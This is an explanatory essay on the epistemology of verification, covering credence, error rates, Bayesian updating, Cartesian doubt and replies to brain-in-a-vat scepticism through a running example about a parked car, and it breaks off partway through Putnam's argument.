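# The limits of verifying hard questions: fallible evaluators, scepticism and the oversight of AI claims

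## What does it mean to verify a claim, and to be certain of it?

To verify a claim is to check whether it is true. Scientists verify results, courts verify testimony, and people increasingly have to verify the statements of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An evaluator is any person, group, institution or program that judges whether a claim is true. Whether an evaluator can ever be certain of the answer to a hard question is an old problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Much of the difficulty arises because people use words with different meanings interchangeably in ordinary speech.

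### Truth, belief, knowledge, credence and certainty

Suppose Sally parked her car in the library lot this morning. At three in the afternoon a colleague asks where the car is, and she says it is in the library lot. Whether her claim is true depends only on whether the car is there at three o'clock, not on her memory or her confidence.

Sally believes the claim if she thinks it is true. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that follows the rules of probability. Sally might have a credence of only 0.9 in the claim, because her brother has a spare key and sometimes borrows the car without asking. Her credence that the car is gone should then be 0.1.

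Knowledge requires more than true belief. If Sally had forgotten where she parked and guessed the right lot, few people would say that she knew. The traditional account therefore adds justification, or good grounds. Even justified true belief may not be enough. Lewis (1996) pointed out in *Elusive knowledge* that someone who correctly believes a lottery ticket will lose does not know it, however many tickets there are. Nearly all epistemologists agree that nobody can know something false, but a draft book chapter, *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), argues for counting any well-justified belief as knowledge, because for claims about the world nobody has access to truth beyond the strength of the evidence. The drawback is that Sally could "know" her car is in the lot while her brother is driving it to the coast. The majority usage is more useful here because it distinguishes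 a well-supported judgement from one that is also right.

Certainty has at least two senses. Moon, in *Certainty*, distinguishes psychological certainty, an extremely high degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, which concerns how good the grounds are. Sally could feel no doubt about where her car is parked only because she has forgotten that someone could have moved it with the spare key. In the strict sense, certainty requires grounds that leave no possibility of error. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, requires that Sally be fully warranted in her belief and have no legitimate grounds to doubt it, and the spare key is a legitimate ground for doubt.

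The strict sense of certainty is hard to define precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) considers four definitions: a belief is certain if nobody can doubt it, if it could not be mistaken, if it has the highest justification, or if no further truth could undermine it. It finds problems with each and concludes that no fully satisfactory account exists. It also describes a weaker standard, Descartes's "moral certainty", which is enough for ordinary life even though the belief could be false. Sally relies on something like this when she walks to the lot after work instead of ordering a taxi.

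Knowledge and certainty seem to be different in ordinary talk. Moon reports the philosopher Jason Stanley's observation that someone who says they know Bill came to the party, and then adds that they are in fact certain of it, has told the listener something more.

### Verification as a procedure

Sally phones a friend whose office overlooks the lot and asks whether the car is there. This is a check, which takes a claim and returns a verdict, and the verdict can be wrong in two ways. The false-accept rate is the share of false claims that the check passes as true. For the friend, it is how often he says the car is there on days when it is gone, perhaps because a similar grey hatchback is parked in the same row. The false-reject rate is the share of true claims that the check rejects, as when the friend misses the car because it is behind a van. Suppose his false-accept rate is 10% and his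 false-reject rate is 5%.

Both error rates are needed to judge a check. A friend who answers "yes" without getting up to look never rejects a true claim, but he also accepts every false one. Making a check stricter can reduce one error while increasing the other. If the friend says yes only after reading the number plate, he will accept fewer lookalikes but miss more cars whose plates he cannot see. Reducing both errors usually takes more time, skill or access. The friend could go down to the lot, for example, but he has a meeting and not enough time. Bounded verification is checking under such limits, and it supports a claim to some degree and under stated assumptions.

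The assumptions deserve as much attention as the error rates. The friend's report is useful only if he knows which car is Sally's, is looking at the right lot and is telling the truth, and his looking out of the window tests none of this. Sally can test some of it by asking him to describe the car, but then she assumes that he is describing what he sees rather than what he remembers. Relying on the error rates also means assuming that today is like the days when they were measured. If a thief has left a lookalike in the space, the 10% figure no longer applies.

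### Four ways in which a question can be hard

Sally's question is easy, in that somebody can walk over and look. Other questions resist checking, and for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a claim can't be verified because the reasoning required is too long. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but there are far too many possible games to work through. More observation or a more honest witness would not help.

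Sometimes the fact that would settle a claim is latent, meaning that the evaluator's observations do not directly show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether the number of people alive at this precise moment is even. The number must be even or odd, but nobody has any reason to favour either answer, and clever reasoning cannot make up for the missing observation.

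The outcome may also lie in the future. In ten years we will know whether Sally's car still runs, but that is too late for someone deciding today whether to buy it. Philosophers since Aristotle have disputed whether such claims are already true or false. Whichever side is right, an evaluator can work with credences in the meantime.

Finally, the terms of the question may be vague or contested. One example is whether a car aerial with a tiny dent is straight. The philosopher Peter Unger held that words like "straight" and "flat" are absolute, so they don't apply to anything with even the smallest bend or bump. On his view the question has a determinate answer, and for almost every real object that answer is no. Moon contrasts this with Bob Beddor's view that the standard depends on context, so that a microscopic dent disqualifies a satellite's antenna but not a television's. If Beddor is right,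 the question has no answer until somebody supplies the standard, and two evaluators who give opposite answers may not disagree, because they may be using different standards.

Fixing the standard does not remove every borderline case. Some philosophers think there is a sharp cut-off that nobody can locate, so a borderline claim is true or false but nobody can tell which. Others think borderline claims are neither true nor false. If so, a false-accept rate is meaningless for those claims, because there is no correct answer to score the evaluator against. With contested words such as "fair" or "safe", people also disagree about which standard they ought to use, and better measurement will not settle that disagreement.

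### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

Sally remembers parking her car in the library lot. She would have the same memory if her brother had taken the car at noon, so her grounds for believing it is there do not exclude error. Fallibilists hold that she can still know where the car is, because knowledge does not require grounds that exclude every possibility of error. Infallibilists hold that knowledge does require such grounds. On the usual forms of both views, Sally does not know that the car is in the lot if it has gone.

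Most people find the sentence "I know it's in the lot, but I might be wrong" jarring. Lewis treated the apparent contradiction as real, writing that to speak of knowledge despite uneliminated possibilities of error "just sounds contradictory". But such possibilities are everywhere, so plain infallibilism, which requires eliminating all of them, leaves us with almost no knowledge. Lewis proposed instead that a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for those "that we are properly ignoring". One of his rules is that nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case. So if the brother has the car, Sally was wrong to ignore that possibility, whether or not she could have told that he had it. Lewis accepted this consequence. His account therefore explains what knowledge is without giving Sally any way to find out whether she has it.

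Fallibilists have several replies. One, from Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, is that the sentence can be true but misleading. A speaker who knows something normally just says it, so "I might be wrong" suggests that the speaker does not know. Stoutenburg raises a strong objection to this reply in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*. A speaker can normally take back such a suggestion. For example, someone who says "I don't like Zeke" can explain that they feel neutral about him. But when Sally adds "and I really do know that it's there", the clash gets worse.

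It is less damaging to fallibilism itself. Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, grants that the sentence is false whenever someone says it, but attributes this to the act of saying it. When Sally asserts that she knows, she limits the possibilities under discussion to those in which the car is there, and "I might be wrong" is false within that range. His best evidence is that "I think I know that it is 6pm, but my clock could be broken" sounds normal, which it should not if "could be" simply meant "for all I know". *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) rejects that explanation and holds that the sentence really is contradictory, but adds that this is compatible with knowing something on a basis that does not entail it. So the odd sound of the sentence does not settle whether a memory like Sally's is good enough for knowledge, and the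 dispute over the word "know" does not affect the chance that her brother has the car.

Defining an infallible belief as one that "could not have been wrong" fails in mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false and so even a lucky guess at one would count as infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative test based on how probable the grounds make the claim. If a method gives true answers 90% of the time, a belief reached by that method is fallible even if it is a necessary truth.

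### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. A credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, nine parts for and one against. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the bar read as "given":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

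Sally starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is there, and her friend says that he sees it. He says this 95% of the time when the car is there and 10% of the time when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Her new odds are 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.99. If he had said that the car was missing, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.90, or 1 to 18, and her odds would have fallen to 1 to 2, a credence of one third.

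Suppose instead that the brother takes the car nineteen days out of twenty, so the odds of finding it in the lot are 1 to 19. The friend looks, with the same error rates as before, and says yes. The new odds are 9.5 to 19, and Sally's credence is again one third. The claim is still probably false, even though it passed a check with a 10% false-accept rate. People often confuse the false-accept rate, which is the share of false claims that get accepted, with the share of accepted claims that are false.

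Credences of exactly 0 and 1 behave differently from all the others. Odds of zero multiplied by any finite number are still zero. A credence of 1 in a hypothesis is a credence of 0 in its negation, so it is equally stuck. If Sally gives a credence of 1 to the car's being in the lot, then an empty space and a confession from her brother leave her exactly where she was, and she must conclude that her eyes are failing and her brother is lying. (If she gave the evidence itself a credence of 0, the rule would divide by zero and tell her nothing.)

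An essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, makes the same point with logarithms. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which raises the credence to about 0.01. Credences of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move a credence to either. Passing a check with a false-accept rate of exactly zero would raise the credence to 1 in one step, but only for someone already certain that the rate is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting regress, in which grounds can confer a probability of 1 only if they have a probability of 1 themselves.

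Regularity is the Bayesian principle that a rational person should assign probability 0 only to impossible claims and 1 only to necessary ones, such as logical truths. Pruss (2021) presents the problem of being stuck at zero as an epistemological reason for regularity, not merely a technical one. But infinite cases pose a problem for the principle. In *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, Pruss (2012) gives the example of a coin tossed forever, which could land heads every time even though standard mathematics gives this outcome a probability of zero. Some defenders of regularity answer with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

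Timothy Williamson argues that this will not work. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads should also be x, since it is the same process started one toss later. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has probability ½, and then all the rest must too, which has probability x. So x = ½x, which is true only if x is zero. A defender can deny that the two sequences are equally probable. But according to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, physical laws that are the same at every place and time could then no longer fix the chances.

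A second difficulty is that the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has recognised. An ideal reasoner would therefore be certain about what follows from the rules of chess, but real reasoners are not, and someone who has just read a long proof may sensibly keep their credence slightly below 1 in case the proof contains a slip. Williamson assigns a probability of 1 to everything a person knows and lets that probability fall if later evidence destroys the knowledge, so he has to give up the idea that credences change only by conditioning. None of these disputes gives Sally a reason to set her credence about the car at exactly 1.

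### Two different worries

Sally can doubt her answer because her brother may have the car, or because her friend may have seen the wrong hatchback. These are doubts about one particular judgement, and they have ordinary sources such as poor eyesight, bad memory and careless reasoning. More checking helps with them. Sally can walk to the lot, and in Moon's example, a person who seems to hear rain that might only be wind looks out of the window.

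She can also wonder whether the lot exists at all, or whether she is a brain in a vat and a computer is feeding her the experience of a life with cars in it. Walking to the lot doesn't reduce this doubt. If the deception is perfect, she will see a car whether or not she is in a vat, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and her odds don't change. The doubt also applies equally to everything she believes about the world around her, so it gives her no reason to trust her friend's eyesight less than her own. The ordinary worry, by contrast, varies with the claim and the evaluator, and evidence can greatly reduce it even where it cannot remove it.

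## Why does the brain-in-a-vat argument seem to rule out knowledge?

The worry that all of a person's experience might be misleading got its best-known early form in Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He wanted to find something in the sciences that nobody could have a reason to doubt, so he decided to withhold assent from anything not entirely certain, as he would from something plainly false. He meant this as a rule for inquiry and not for daily life. Elsewhere he said that people would rightly think a man insane if he starved because he couldn't be certain that his food was free of poison.

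### What each doubt leaves standing

Descartes begins with the senses, which sometimes mislead him about things that are tiny or far away. He thinks it prudent never to trust completely anything that has deceived him even once. Sally's friend has this problem when he looks for her car from his office window. But these errors give Descartes little reason to doubt things close at hand, such as that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a piece of paper.

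Descartes has often been convinced in his sleep that he was sitting by the fire in his robe when he was undressed in bed, and he finds no certain sign that separates waking from sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) distinguishes two doubts. The first is that he may be dreaming now, which casts doubt on whatever he currently sees. The second is that his waking experience may come from the same source as his dreams, so there might be no outside world at all. Critics object that he must be able to tell dreams from waking to say that they are alike. The entry replies that he only needs to compare what he takes to be dreams with what he takes to be waking, whether or not he sorts them correctly.

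Even in a dream, some things would still be true. A painter who invents a siren still has to use real colours, and Descartes thinks that dreams similarly need simple ingredients such as shape, number, place and time. Arithmetic and geometry deal only with these, and two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

Descartes' last doubt is about his creator. An all-powerful God could have made a world with no earth or sky that looked the same to him, and could also make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. A dreamer may still reason properly from false material, but this deceiver could damage the reasoning itself. The encyclopedia entry compares the mind to a calculator that may be defective. Someone who suspects the calculator has a reason to doubt every sum it produces, however simple, even without finding an error. So even if two and three necessarily make five, Descartes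 could still lack a good reason to trust the faculty he uses to add them.

Descartes's doubt does not depend much on the deceiver's power. If he came about by fate or chance instead, he thinks it even more likely that his mind is too imperfect to get anything right. He introduces the "malicious demon" only after making this argument. His old opinions keep coming back out of habit, so he resists them by pretending that a demon is tricking him.

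### Why "I exist" survives

The demon can deceive Descartes only if Descartes exists. However the demon misleads him, he must exist while he is thinking, and doubting his own existence is a form of thinking. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, after the Latin for "I think".

Descartes's "I think, therefore I exist" establishes very little. "I am walking, therefore I exist" does not work, because he might only be dreaming that he is walking, but "I seem to be walking, therefore I exist" does. Nor can he show that he existed last Tuesday by remembering what he thought then, because the memory could be false. Similarly, Sally can be certain that she exists and that she seems to remember parking a car, but this does not establish that the car exists.

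Bertrand Russell thought Descartes was entitled to claim only "there are thoughts", not "I think". One reply is that a pain is always felt from a point of view, so whoever feels it is aware of it as their own. That seems right about pain, but it doesn't settle what the "I" is, which Descartes says at this stage he does not yet know.

### God and the Cartesian circle

Descartes next asks what made "I exist" so convincing, and finds only that he perceives it very clearly and distinctly. He proposes a general rule that whatever he perceives in this way is true. He can't rely on this rule while a deceiver remains possible, so he tries to prove that his creator is a perfect God. He holds that the cause of an idea must contain at least as much reality as the idea represents, and that he is too imperfect to have caused his own idea of a perfect being. He concludes that God exists, and that God does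 not deceive, because deception is a defect.

This seems to imply that people never make mistakes, which they do. Descartes blames free will, which lets people assent to things they do not clearly understand. But when he perceives something clearly and distinctly, he can't help assenting. An error there would be God's fault, and a perfect God would not allow it.

Fordham University's *The Cartesian Circle* collects the objections that followed. The theologian Antoine Arnauld asked how Descartes avoids reasoning in a circle. Descartes says that we can trust clear perception only because God exists, but we can be sure that God exists only because we perceive it clearly. Descartes replied that nobody can doubt a proof while attending to its steps. We need God's guarantee later, when we remember having proved something but no longer have the steps in mind. An atheist can therefore be clearly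 aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Descartes denies that this is true knowledge, because the atheist has no answer to the suggestion that his mind goes wrong even about what seems most evident.

Most Descartes scholars now think that he did not simply assume his rule to prove it, but they disagree about what he did instead. Some hold that the possibility of a deceiver never gave him reason to doubt the premises of his proof of God. They have to explain why he can doubt that "two and three make five" but not a much stranger principle about the reality of causes. Others hold that the doubt applies to everything, and that Descartes accepts his premises because he can't help it while he attends to them. In that case the doubt should return as soon as his attention wanders, and it should count against the proof of God too.

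The *Descartes' Epistemology* entry describes a possible solution in which repeated meditation makes God's existence self-evident and a deceiving creator literally unthinkable. This might give Descartes psychological certainty, but it is much less clear that it gives him epistemic certainty, since a good enough deceiver could presumably make the truth unthinkable too.

### From the demon to the vat

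Later philosophers raised the same doubt without the demon. Gilbert Harman described a brain-in-a-vat scenario in 1973, and Hilary Putnam made it famous in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (Wright, 1992) quotes Putnam's description. An evil scientist removes a person's brain and keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients, and a computer connected to the nerve endings supplies all of the person's experience. If Sally were the victim and decided to walk to the lot, the computer would give her the feeling of walking and then the sight of a grey hatchback. It could also give her the experience of reading about brains in vats and finding the idea absurd.

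The details of the story affect which beliefs it makes false. If the scientist took Sally's brain last night, her car could still be in the library lot, and her belief about it would be true. Putnam therefore also considered a more extreme case. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes, the universe contains only brains, a vat and a laboratory of supercomputers. It arose by chance, nobody is running it, and the brains have always been there. In that universe there are no cars. (Putnam introduced this case because he thought he could prove that we are not in it.)

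### The closure argument

The scenario does not show that anybody is in a vat. A sceptic needs an argument to get from the possibility to a conclusion about knowledge, and the most common one relies on closure. This is the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. Applied to Sally, the argument goes:

1. Sally knows that having a body entails not being a bodiless brain in a vat.
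2. If Sally knows that she has a body, and knows that this entails that she is not a bodiless brain in a vat, then she is in a position to know that she is not one. (This is an instance of closure.)
3. Sally is not in a position to know that she is not a bodiless brain in a vat.
4. Therefore, Sally does not know that she has a body.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose that all three premises are true and that Sally knows she has a body. By premise 1, she also knows that having a body entails not being in a vat. By premise 2, she is then in a position to know that she is not in a vat, which contradicts premise 3. So if the premises are true, she does not know that she has a body. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

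Premise 1 follows from what the words mean. Closure is hard to give up because people constantly use deduction to extend what they know. If Sally knows that her car is in the library lot, she can work out that it is not at the station. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives a shorter version, whose first premise is that anyone who knows some claim P also knows that they are not in a vat. That premise relies on closure and is plausible only when P is incompatible with being in a vat. "I have a body" meets that condition, but "My car is in the library lot" meets it only in a version like Putnam's extreme one, in which cars do not exist.

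The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* supports the remaining premise, premise 3, by pointing out that Sally would have exactly the same conscious experiences in either case.

### The underdetermination argument

The same observation leads to a separate argument that does not use closure:

1. Sally's evidence supports the claim that she has a body no better than it supports the claim that she is a bodiless brain in a vat.
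2. These two claims are incompatible.
3. If a person's evidence does not favour a claim over an incompatible alternative, the person does not know the claim.
4. Therefore, Sally does not know that she has a body.

Premise 3 is the underdetermination principle, which concerns how evidence supports a claim. Closure concerns how knowledge passes from one claim to another, so rejecting closure does not answer this second argument. The closure argument is valid without the underdetermination principle. But a sceptic who defends the closure argument's third premise by saying that Sally's evidence would be the same in the vat is relying on something very close to that principle.

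Fallibilism does not refute the underdetermination argument either. It allows for knowledge despite some possibility of error, but according to the underdetermination argument, Sally's grounds do not favour the truth over the error at all.

### Why looking again does not help

Bayes' rule gives a numerical version of the problem. Suppose Sally starts with a credence of 0.999 that she lives in an ordinary world and 0.001 that she is in Putnam's carless universe, so her odds are 999 to 1. In an ordinary world there is a 90% chance that she will see her car when she walks to the lot, because her brother sometimes borrows it. The computer simulates a brother with the same habits, so she has a 90% chance of seeming to see it in the vat too. She walks over and sees the car:

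new odds = 999/1 × 0.9/0.9 = 999/1

The odds have not changed. They would also have stayed the same if the space had been empty, because the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.1, which is 1. Going back a thousand times would not change them either, since each visit would multiply them by 1.

Her walk still tells her something about her brother. Assume for simplicity that she can't mistake the car from close up:

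| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of seeming to see the car | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, car in the lot | 0.8991 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary world, car gone | 0.0999 | 0 | 0 |
| Vat | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The check raises her credence that the car is there from about 0.9 to 0.999 by removing all her worry about her brother. It doesn't reduce her worry about the vat, and further observation can't raise her credence any higher.

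The result depends on the simulation being perfect. Suppose the computer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a visible glitch each day, and the ordinary world never produced one. Each day without a glitch would then multiply the odds in favour of the ordinary world by 1/0.999, or about 1.001. After 10,000 such days, roughly 27 years, the odds would have grown by a factor of about 22,000. Sceptics specify a perfect simulation because experience would be good evidence against one with visible flaws.

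The calculation also doesn't determine what Sally's odds should have been at the start. If she began at 999 to 1 against being in a vat, she can remain very confident that she isn't in one. If she began at 1 to 1, her odds stay there, and her credence that the car is in the lot can never exceed one half. To get the more worrying result, a sceptic must argue that she had no right to favour the ordinary world before she looked at anything. Her observations can't settle that, because they all have a likelihood ratio of 1.

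### What the argument threatens

None of this makes Sally's beliefs any less likely to be true. If she is not in a vat, her car is in the lot whether or not she can answer the sceptic. The closure and underdetermination arguments threaten her knowledge that the car is there. Certainty in the strict sense is easier to attack, because the sceptic needs only the claim that her experience does not rule out the vat. Someone could accept that claim and still reject both arguments about knowledge.

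The vat argument also threatens fewer beliefs than Descartes's deceiver did. "Two and three make five" does not entail that Sally has a body or that she is outside a vat, so the closure argument does not apply to it. To threaten arithmetic, the sceptic has to suppose that the computer interferes with her reasoning as well as her experience. The closure argument also does not apply to whether White can force a win at chess, which nobody can work out, even though it does apply to Sally's belief that she has a body.

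The argument applies equally to easy and hard claims about the outside world. Suppose that, leaving vats aside, Sally is practically certain that she owns a car and has a credence of 0.6 that it will still run in ten years. If she then allows a credence of 0.001 that she is a brain in a vat in a universe without cars, her credences fall by the same proportion, to 0.999 and 0.5994. The second claim is harder to verify because she can't yet observe whether the car will run in ten years, and that difficulty doesn't depend on the brain-in-a-vat argument.

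## Which replies to the sceptic work, and do any of them restore certainty?

The closure argument relies on an entailment, the closure principle and the claim that Sally can't know she is outside the vat. The underdetermination argument relies on the claim that her evidence doesn't favour the ordinary world. Philosophers have attacked each of these claims, and a few have accepted them but argued that the consequences are less serious than the sceptic thinks.

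### Moore's two hands

In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then the other and said "and here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed, and therefore that external things existed. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) list his conditions for a good proof: the premises must differ from the conclusion, the person giving the proof must know them, and the conclusion must follow. A sceptic will deny that Moore knew his premises.

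Moore compared his case to a dispute about misprints. If A says a page contains three misprints and B doubts it, A can prove it by pointing to each one. This works only if it is certain that each one is a misprint, and Moore thought that if anyone could ever be certain of that, he was certain of his hand. He admitted that he couldn't prove he was awake, because he couldn't list all his evidence for it. But he thought it was a mistake to infer that he didn't know it, since people can know things they cannot prove.

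Philosophers have adapted this into a reply to the vat argument. Sally knows she has a body. Having a body entails not being a bodiless brain in a vat, so she is in a position to know she is not one. The reply keeps the sceptic's entailment and the closure principle but rejects the claim that she can't know this.

Crispin Wright objects that this reasoning can't give Sally a reason she did not already have. Suppose she looks at her car and infers that it is not a lookalike left by a thief. What she sees supports "that is my car" only if she already has some reason to discount lookalikes, so it can't also supply that reason. Roger White made a related point with probabilities. Let E be Sally's experience of seeming to see a hand, and V the hypothesis that she has this experience but no hand. V guarantees E, so Bayes' rule gives:

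P(V | E) = P(V) / P(E)

If V starts with a probability of 0.001 and E with 0.5, then V rises to 0.002 when she looks. Her experience has made the deception more probable, so the experience can hardly be her reason for rejecting it.

James Pryor replies that an experience of a hand immediately justifies Sally's belief in the hand, unless she has some reason for doubt. She doesn't first have to rule out every way the experience could mislead her. Moore's reasoning would then be sound for someone with no doubts, though it couldn't persuade anyone who has them. Pryor has to explain the calculation too, and he questions whether ordinary probabilities can represent a person who has not yet formed any opinion. Even if he is right, Sally's belief still rests on an experience she could have in a vat, so Moore can claim certainty only in a weaker sense than the strict one.

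### Giving up closure

Fred Dretske's 1970 paper "Epistemic Operators" describes a visitor to a zoo who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say the visitor knows they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. But the visitor has not checked for paint, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules, even though the first claim obviously entails the second. On his view, the closure principle is therefore false, and the sceptic can't use it.

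In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick gave a general account of why closure fails. He held that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it by the same method. To apply the test, one looks at situations where the claim is false but which are otherwise most like the actual one.

Suppose Sally has walked to the lot and is looking at her car. If the car were not there, the most likely reason is that her brother had borrowed it. She would see an empty space and would not believe that the car was there, so her belief is sensitive. Now take her belief that she is not a brain in a vat in a universe without cars. If that were false, she would be in the vat, everything would look the same, and she would still believe that she wasn't. This belief is insensitive. So she knows that her car is in the lot and does not know that she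 is outside the vat. ("I have a body" is an awkward case for Nozick, because it is unclear what Sally's situation would be if she had no body.)

Sensitivity has strange results even outside brain-in-a-vat cases. Saul Kripke imagined a region full of fake barns, none of which could be red. If someone there sees a real red barn, their belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because a fake would not be red. Their belief that it is a barn is insensitive, because a white fake might have been there instead. Sensitivity therefore implies that they know it is a red barn but not that it is a barn, which is hard to accept. Fred Adams and Murray Clarke reply on Nozick's behalf that the person's method is seeing something red and barn-shaped, and that this method would not have led them to believe in a barn if there had been only a white fake.

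Ernest Sosa's example is harder to answer. A man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and surely knows that it will soon be in the basement. Yet if it had caught on something on the way down, he would still believe that it was about to arrive. Requiring sensitivity would rule out much of what people ordinarily know about things they can't currently see.

Roush (2010), in *Closure on Skepticism*, argues that nobody needs to give up closure, because the sceptic's entailment fails. A brain in a vat could have hands attached to it, so having hands does not entail being outside a vat. Philosophers usually repair the argument by saying that having hands entails not being a *handless* brain in a vat. Roush replies that this conclusion is trivial. A woman with hands is also not a handless person with high blood pressure, but she could still have high blood pressure.

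People fear the brain-in-a-vat scenario because it involves systematic deception, and having a body as well as a brain does not rule that out. Roush imagines a person whose arms work normally and rest on a real table while everything else they experience comes from a video game. Even if a chair, a lamp and a sink were also real, the rest of the world would still be in doubt.

Roush's criticism also applies to a conclusion about a *bodiless* brain in a vat. The sceptic can insist that Sally does not know even the weaker claim that she is not a bodiless brain in a vat, because she would have the same experiences if she were one. But then the argument covers only one kind of deception, and the sceptic needs a different argument to cover the others.

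### Changing the standard for "knows"

David Lewis and Keith DeRose keep closure and hold that the standard for "knows" depends on the conversation. When Sally comes back from the lot and tells a colleague that she knows where her car is, the relevant possibilities involve her brother and perhaps a lookalike, but no vats. Her belief is true in all of them, so she does know. By the same standard she also knows that she is not in a vat, because none of the relevant possibilities involves one.

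In "Solving the Skeptical Problem" (1995), DeRose proposed that when someone says that Sally does or doesn't know that a claim is true, the range of relevant possibilities tends to widen until it includes the nearest ones in which the claim is false. If the claim is that her car is in the lot, the range need only include the possibility that her brother borrowed it. But when a sceptic joins the conversation and says she doesn't know that she is not in a vat, the range has to include possibilities in which she is in one. By that standard, she knows neither that she is outside a vat nor that her car is in the lot.

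Lewis reached a similar result with his rule of attention, under which people can't properly ignore a possibility they are attending to. On both accounts, the sceptic's premises and conclusion are all true in the philosophy seminar, but the claim that Sally can't know she is outside the vat is false in the office.

Stephen Schiffer objected that speakers seem unaware of any such shift in "know". A person who is worried by the sceptical argument thinks that it contradicts their everyday claims to know things. If contextualism is right, they have misunderstood a word that they use every day. DeRose can reply that the same happens with "flat". People who call a surface flat feel they must take it back when somebody mentions microscopic bumps, although they said nothing wrong.

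A second, more serious objection is that if the underdetermination argument works, Sally's evidence does not favour the ordinary world at all, so she should fail by low standards as well as high ones. Contextualists answer that she meets the everyday standard because her beliefs match the facts across all nearby possibilities, but that is true only if she is not in a vat. Contextualism therefore explains why sceptical arguments seem convincing but gives Sally no new grounds for thinking she is in the ordinary world.

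### Reliable methods and safe beliefs

Reliabilists make this dependence on the outside world part of their account of knowledge. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer does not have to show that the process is reliable. If Sally's eyesight is in fact reliable, she can know from looking that her car is in the lot. This reply rejects the underdetermination principle, because it allows two people with the same experiences to differ in what they know if one has working eyes and the other is in a vat.

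Sosa proposed a safety condition in 1999 as an alternative to sensitivity. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely, so that it is true in nearly all the nearby possibilities in which they hold it. Safety and sensitivity can give opposite verdicts:

| Sally's belief | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| "My car is in the lot" (from memory) | No: she would still believe it if her brother had the car | No: he could easily have taken it today |
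| "My car is in the lot" (looking at it) | Yes | Yes |
| "My lottery ticket will lose" (before the draw) | No | No, on the usual view that a win is a nearby possibility |
| "I am not a brain in a vat" | No | Yes, if there are no vats nearby |

The last row gives the reply to the sceptic. If Sally lives in an ordinary world, nothing like the vat could easily have happened to her, so her belief that she is outside it is safe. She can know it, so the claim that she can't is false, and we don't have to give up closure. The belief about the rubbish in the chute is also safe, provided that bags rarely get stuck.

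Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer asked about a demon's victim who has the same experiences as Sally and reasons just as carefully. The demon has made all of the victim's methods unreliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that the victim's beliefs are unjustified, which seems unfair. Reliabilists can reply by separating good reasoning from knowledge. The victim is blameless and reasons well but, as expected, knows nothing about the outside world. Goldman also suggested for a time that justification depends on whether a process is reliable in worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one.

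Barry Stroud's complaint is harder to answer. According to reliabilism, Sally knows where her car is if her eyes are reliable, but she wanted to find out whether they are. The reliabilist can reply that she may know this too, if her belief about her eyes is reliable, and that people can know something without knowing that they know it. That reply seems to let her establish that her eyes are reliable just by using them, a problem called bootstrapping. The reliabilist is clearly right that the sceptic has not shown that Sally lacks knowledge, because whether she has it depends on facts the sceptic has not established. But the reply gives her no way to tell whether she has knowledge.

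### Putnam's argument from meaning

Hilary Putnam tried to prove that we are not brains in vats by asking what such a brain could think about. His argument covers only the scenario in which everyone has always been in a vat. It relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal constraint, which says that a word can refer to trees only if there is a suitable causal connection between uses of the word and trees. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection to trees, or even to brains and vats. Its word "vat" might refer instead to vat-like images, or to the electronic impulses or program features that cause them.

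Anthony Brueckner gave a simple version of the argument. With Sally's cars in place of his trees, it runs:

1. If Sally were a lifelong brain in a vat, her word "car" would not refer to cars.
2. Her word "car" refers to cars.
3. Therefore, Sally is not a lifelong brain in a vat.

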